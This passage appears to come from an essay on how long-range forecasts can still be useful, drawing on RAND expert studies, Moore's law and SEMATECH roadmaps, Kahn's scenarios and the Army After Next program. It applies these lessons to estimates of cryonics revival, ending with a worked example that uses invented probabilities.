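Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) gives a good reason to doubt Kott and Perconti's further claim that an inaccurate forecast is worse than none. Gordon and Helmer collected forecasts up to 50 years ahead from 82 experts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere, but did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. They argued that governments already rely on intuition when they plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, and that it is better to get that intuition from experts, systematically and in writing, than to leave it as a casual guess.

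This is almost certainly the RAND report whose forecasts succeeded only 16% of the time in Mullins's study, so writing the guesses down didn't make them accurate. But nobody knows how the unwritten guesses of planners in 1964 turned out, and they may have been worse.

Revival estimates can guide research in the same way. Kaufman's estimate depends heavily on whether preservation keeps enough information, so an experiment on that question would be more useful to him than one on, say, better storage tanks.

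### A forecast that an industry made true

A forecast can also help people coordinate, and the computer chip industry is the best-documented case. A company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment doesn't want to develop a machine years before its customers need it, and a chip maker can't plan a new factory without knowing when the machine will be ready. A shared forecast gives both a date to work toward.

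*Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH, a research group that US chip makers and the Defense Department had set up, decided in 1992 to shorten the time between generations of chip technology from three years to two. Chip makers and their suppliers drew up a roadmap of the technologies that the next generations would need, and by when. They then did extra research on the problems most likely to hold everyone up.

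The first official roadmap, in 1994, still assumed a new generation about every three years, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year pace. Some people in the industry later wanted to slow down because research and factories were so expensive, but Flamm says no company could easily do so while its rivals might keep going.

Gordon Moore similarly called the law named after him "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace (Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*). *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) adds that Moore and his associates at Intel deliberately promoted the law and established the roadmaps. Intel needed other companies to develop materials and equipment on schedule, and the arrangement helped it dominate the industry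 until the mid-2010s.

The success of Moore's law is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, partly because the industry worked to make it true and partly because, as Mollick (2006) argues, people kept revising it. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Over 20 years, the first rate gives a millionfold increase and the second a thousandfold.

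Cryonics can't easily copy what the chip makers did. McKenzie and colleagues have written a research roadmap for preservation, but only a few laboratories work on the problem, and none of them will go bankrupt if another succeeds first. Chip makers were also improving a product that already worked. Ettinger's forecast of worldwide freezer programs in the 1970s didn't bring them about, because few people wanted to build them.

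Some forecasts are useful because they prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. In the discussions printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), Fred Iklé gives the example of someone whose prediction of a population explosion leads people to avert it. A scorer would mark that forecast as a failure, even though it was useful.

### Stories about the future

Herman Kahn, whose list of innovations for 2000 did so badly, also worked with colleagues at RAND in the 1950s to develop scenarios as a planning tool, according to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014). They showed the US Air Force several sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war, some with much better outcomes than others.

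In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) writes that scenarios are meant to make planners consider more possibilities and work through details they would skip in an abstract discussion. A scenario can also serve as an artificial case history when there are few real ones. Kahn insists that it is "not used as a predictive device", and he warns against sticking to the most plausible stories, since history often takes a course that few observers would have believed beforehand.

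A cryonics organization could use scenarios without knowing the chance of revival. If its managers imagine the organization going bankrupt in 2090, they will see that they need a separate fund for the patients and an agreement with someone who would take them in. That plan is useful whether the chance of bankruptcy is 10% or 60%.

Readers often mistake a scenario for a prediction, as they did with Kahn's "surprise-free" scenario, in which current trends continued. Some later planners responded by writing sets of four scenarios, none of them business as usual. Kahn himself mixed the two in *The Year 2000*, which contained both scenarios and a list of innovations he called very likely.

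### What bad forecasts cost

Detail can make a forecast sound better informed than it is. The New York Review of Books quotes the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who in 1965 thought the most likely outcome in Vietnam was that major fighting would "peter out about 1967" and that most objective observers would see an American victory. The war lasted until 1975. The doctors' median of 25.5% is likewise given to a decimal place, although it summarizes guesses.

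People also drop the conditions attached to a forecast. In *Toward the Year 2000*, the scientist Roger Revelle recalls a 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. It already had 190 million in 1965. The forecaster had said that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but everybody ignored this. People could easily quote Merkle's 85% without its conditions too.

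Forecasters can gain authority without having to answer for their mistakes. In the same discussions, Kahn said that someone who describes the future wrongly bears less responsibility than someone who recommends a policy. That is fair if nobody acts on the description, but governments and customers often do. Another participant, Donald Schon, wanted the group either to design a process for using its forecasts or not to publish them. Kahn replied that a committee that met only three times couldn't also produce a program of action.

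The most expensive mistake is to build a plan around one imagined future. In the 1990s, a US Army study called Army After Next predicted light, fast-moving forces that relied on aircraft and sensors, and the Army began a program called Future Combat Systems to build them. A participant in the study writes in War on the Rocks that "we locked too early". The technologies weren't ready in 2000. Most of them matured about 12 years later, but by then the Army had cancelled the program after spending $18 billion on it.

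Army After Next was also one of the five sources whose forecasts averaged 76% in Kott and Perconti's study. A set of forecasts can therefore score well overall and still include one that leads to a very costly plan. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) concludes that the Army needed better forecasting, which would have shown in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. But no forecast is certain, so the Army could also have protected itself by spending in stages and ordering equipment only once the technology it depended on worked.

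Cryonics customers face a version of this problem when they choose a method, since chemical fixation is a heavy bet on emulation.

### Opinion polls that people can score later

Some critics of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argue that its answers about 2100 were closer to an opinion poll than to predictions. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, and an event like human extinction has none. Every extra decade also adds conditions that could change the result. These critics would use the answers only as background and focus on short-range forecasts, which are more accurate and easier to act on.

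This is a fair description of the tournament's answers about 2100, and of every estimate of revival so far. But a poll that records probabilities and dates can be scored later. The answers to Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons were also just opinions in 1997, and 25 years later they provided some of the best available evidence on long-range forecasting.

Muehlhauser gives this as the reason Open Philanthropy planned to keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities, even though he had learned little from old ones. He also admits that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were too imprecise to judge, because staff wrote them quickly and the things that mattered most were hard to define. Precise forecasts take work, and the people who benefit from them may not be born yet. Since individual forecasters have little to gain, foundations and governments have good reason to pay for them.

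### Four tests of a useful forecast

Before relying on a long-range forecast, or publishing one, it helps to ask four questions:

1. Would it change a decision? "Revival will someday be possible" doesn't tell a customer whether to spend $200,000.
2. Does it give a probability and a date?
3. Does it name early signs that people can look for well before that date?
4. Does it say what would lower the probability, and by how much?

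Here is a forecast that passes, with invented numbers. "There is a 3% chance that by the end of 2150 somebody will revive a person who died in the 2030s and whose preservation began within 15 minutes of death. There is a 40% chance that by 2040 researchers will read a simple memory from an animal's vitrified brain in a blind test. If they succeed, my estimate for revival will rise to 6%. If they don't, it will fall to 1%." The numbers are consistent, because 40% of 6% plus 60% of 1% is 3%.

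If preservation costs $200,000 and revival is worth $10 million, paying for preservation is worthwhile when the chance of revival is above 2%. The forecast chance is 3%, so someone who is dying in the 2030s, before the test is decided, should pay if they can count on prompt preservation. A 30-year-old who accepts the same forecast can sign up now and reconsider in 2040. If nobody has read the memory by then, the chance will be 1%, and they should cancel.
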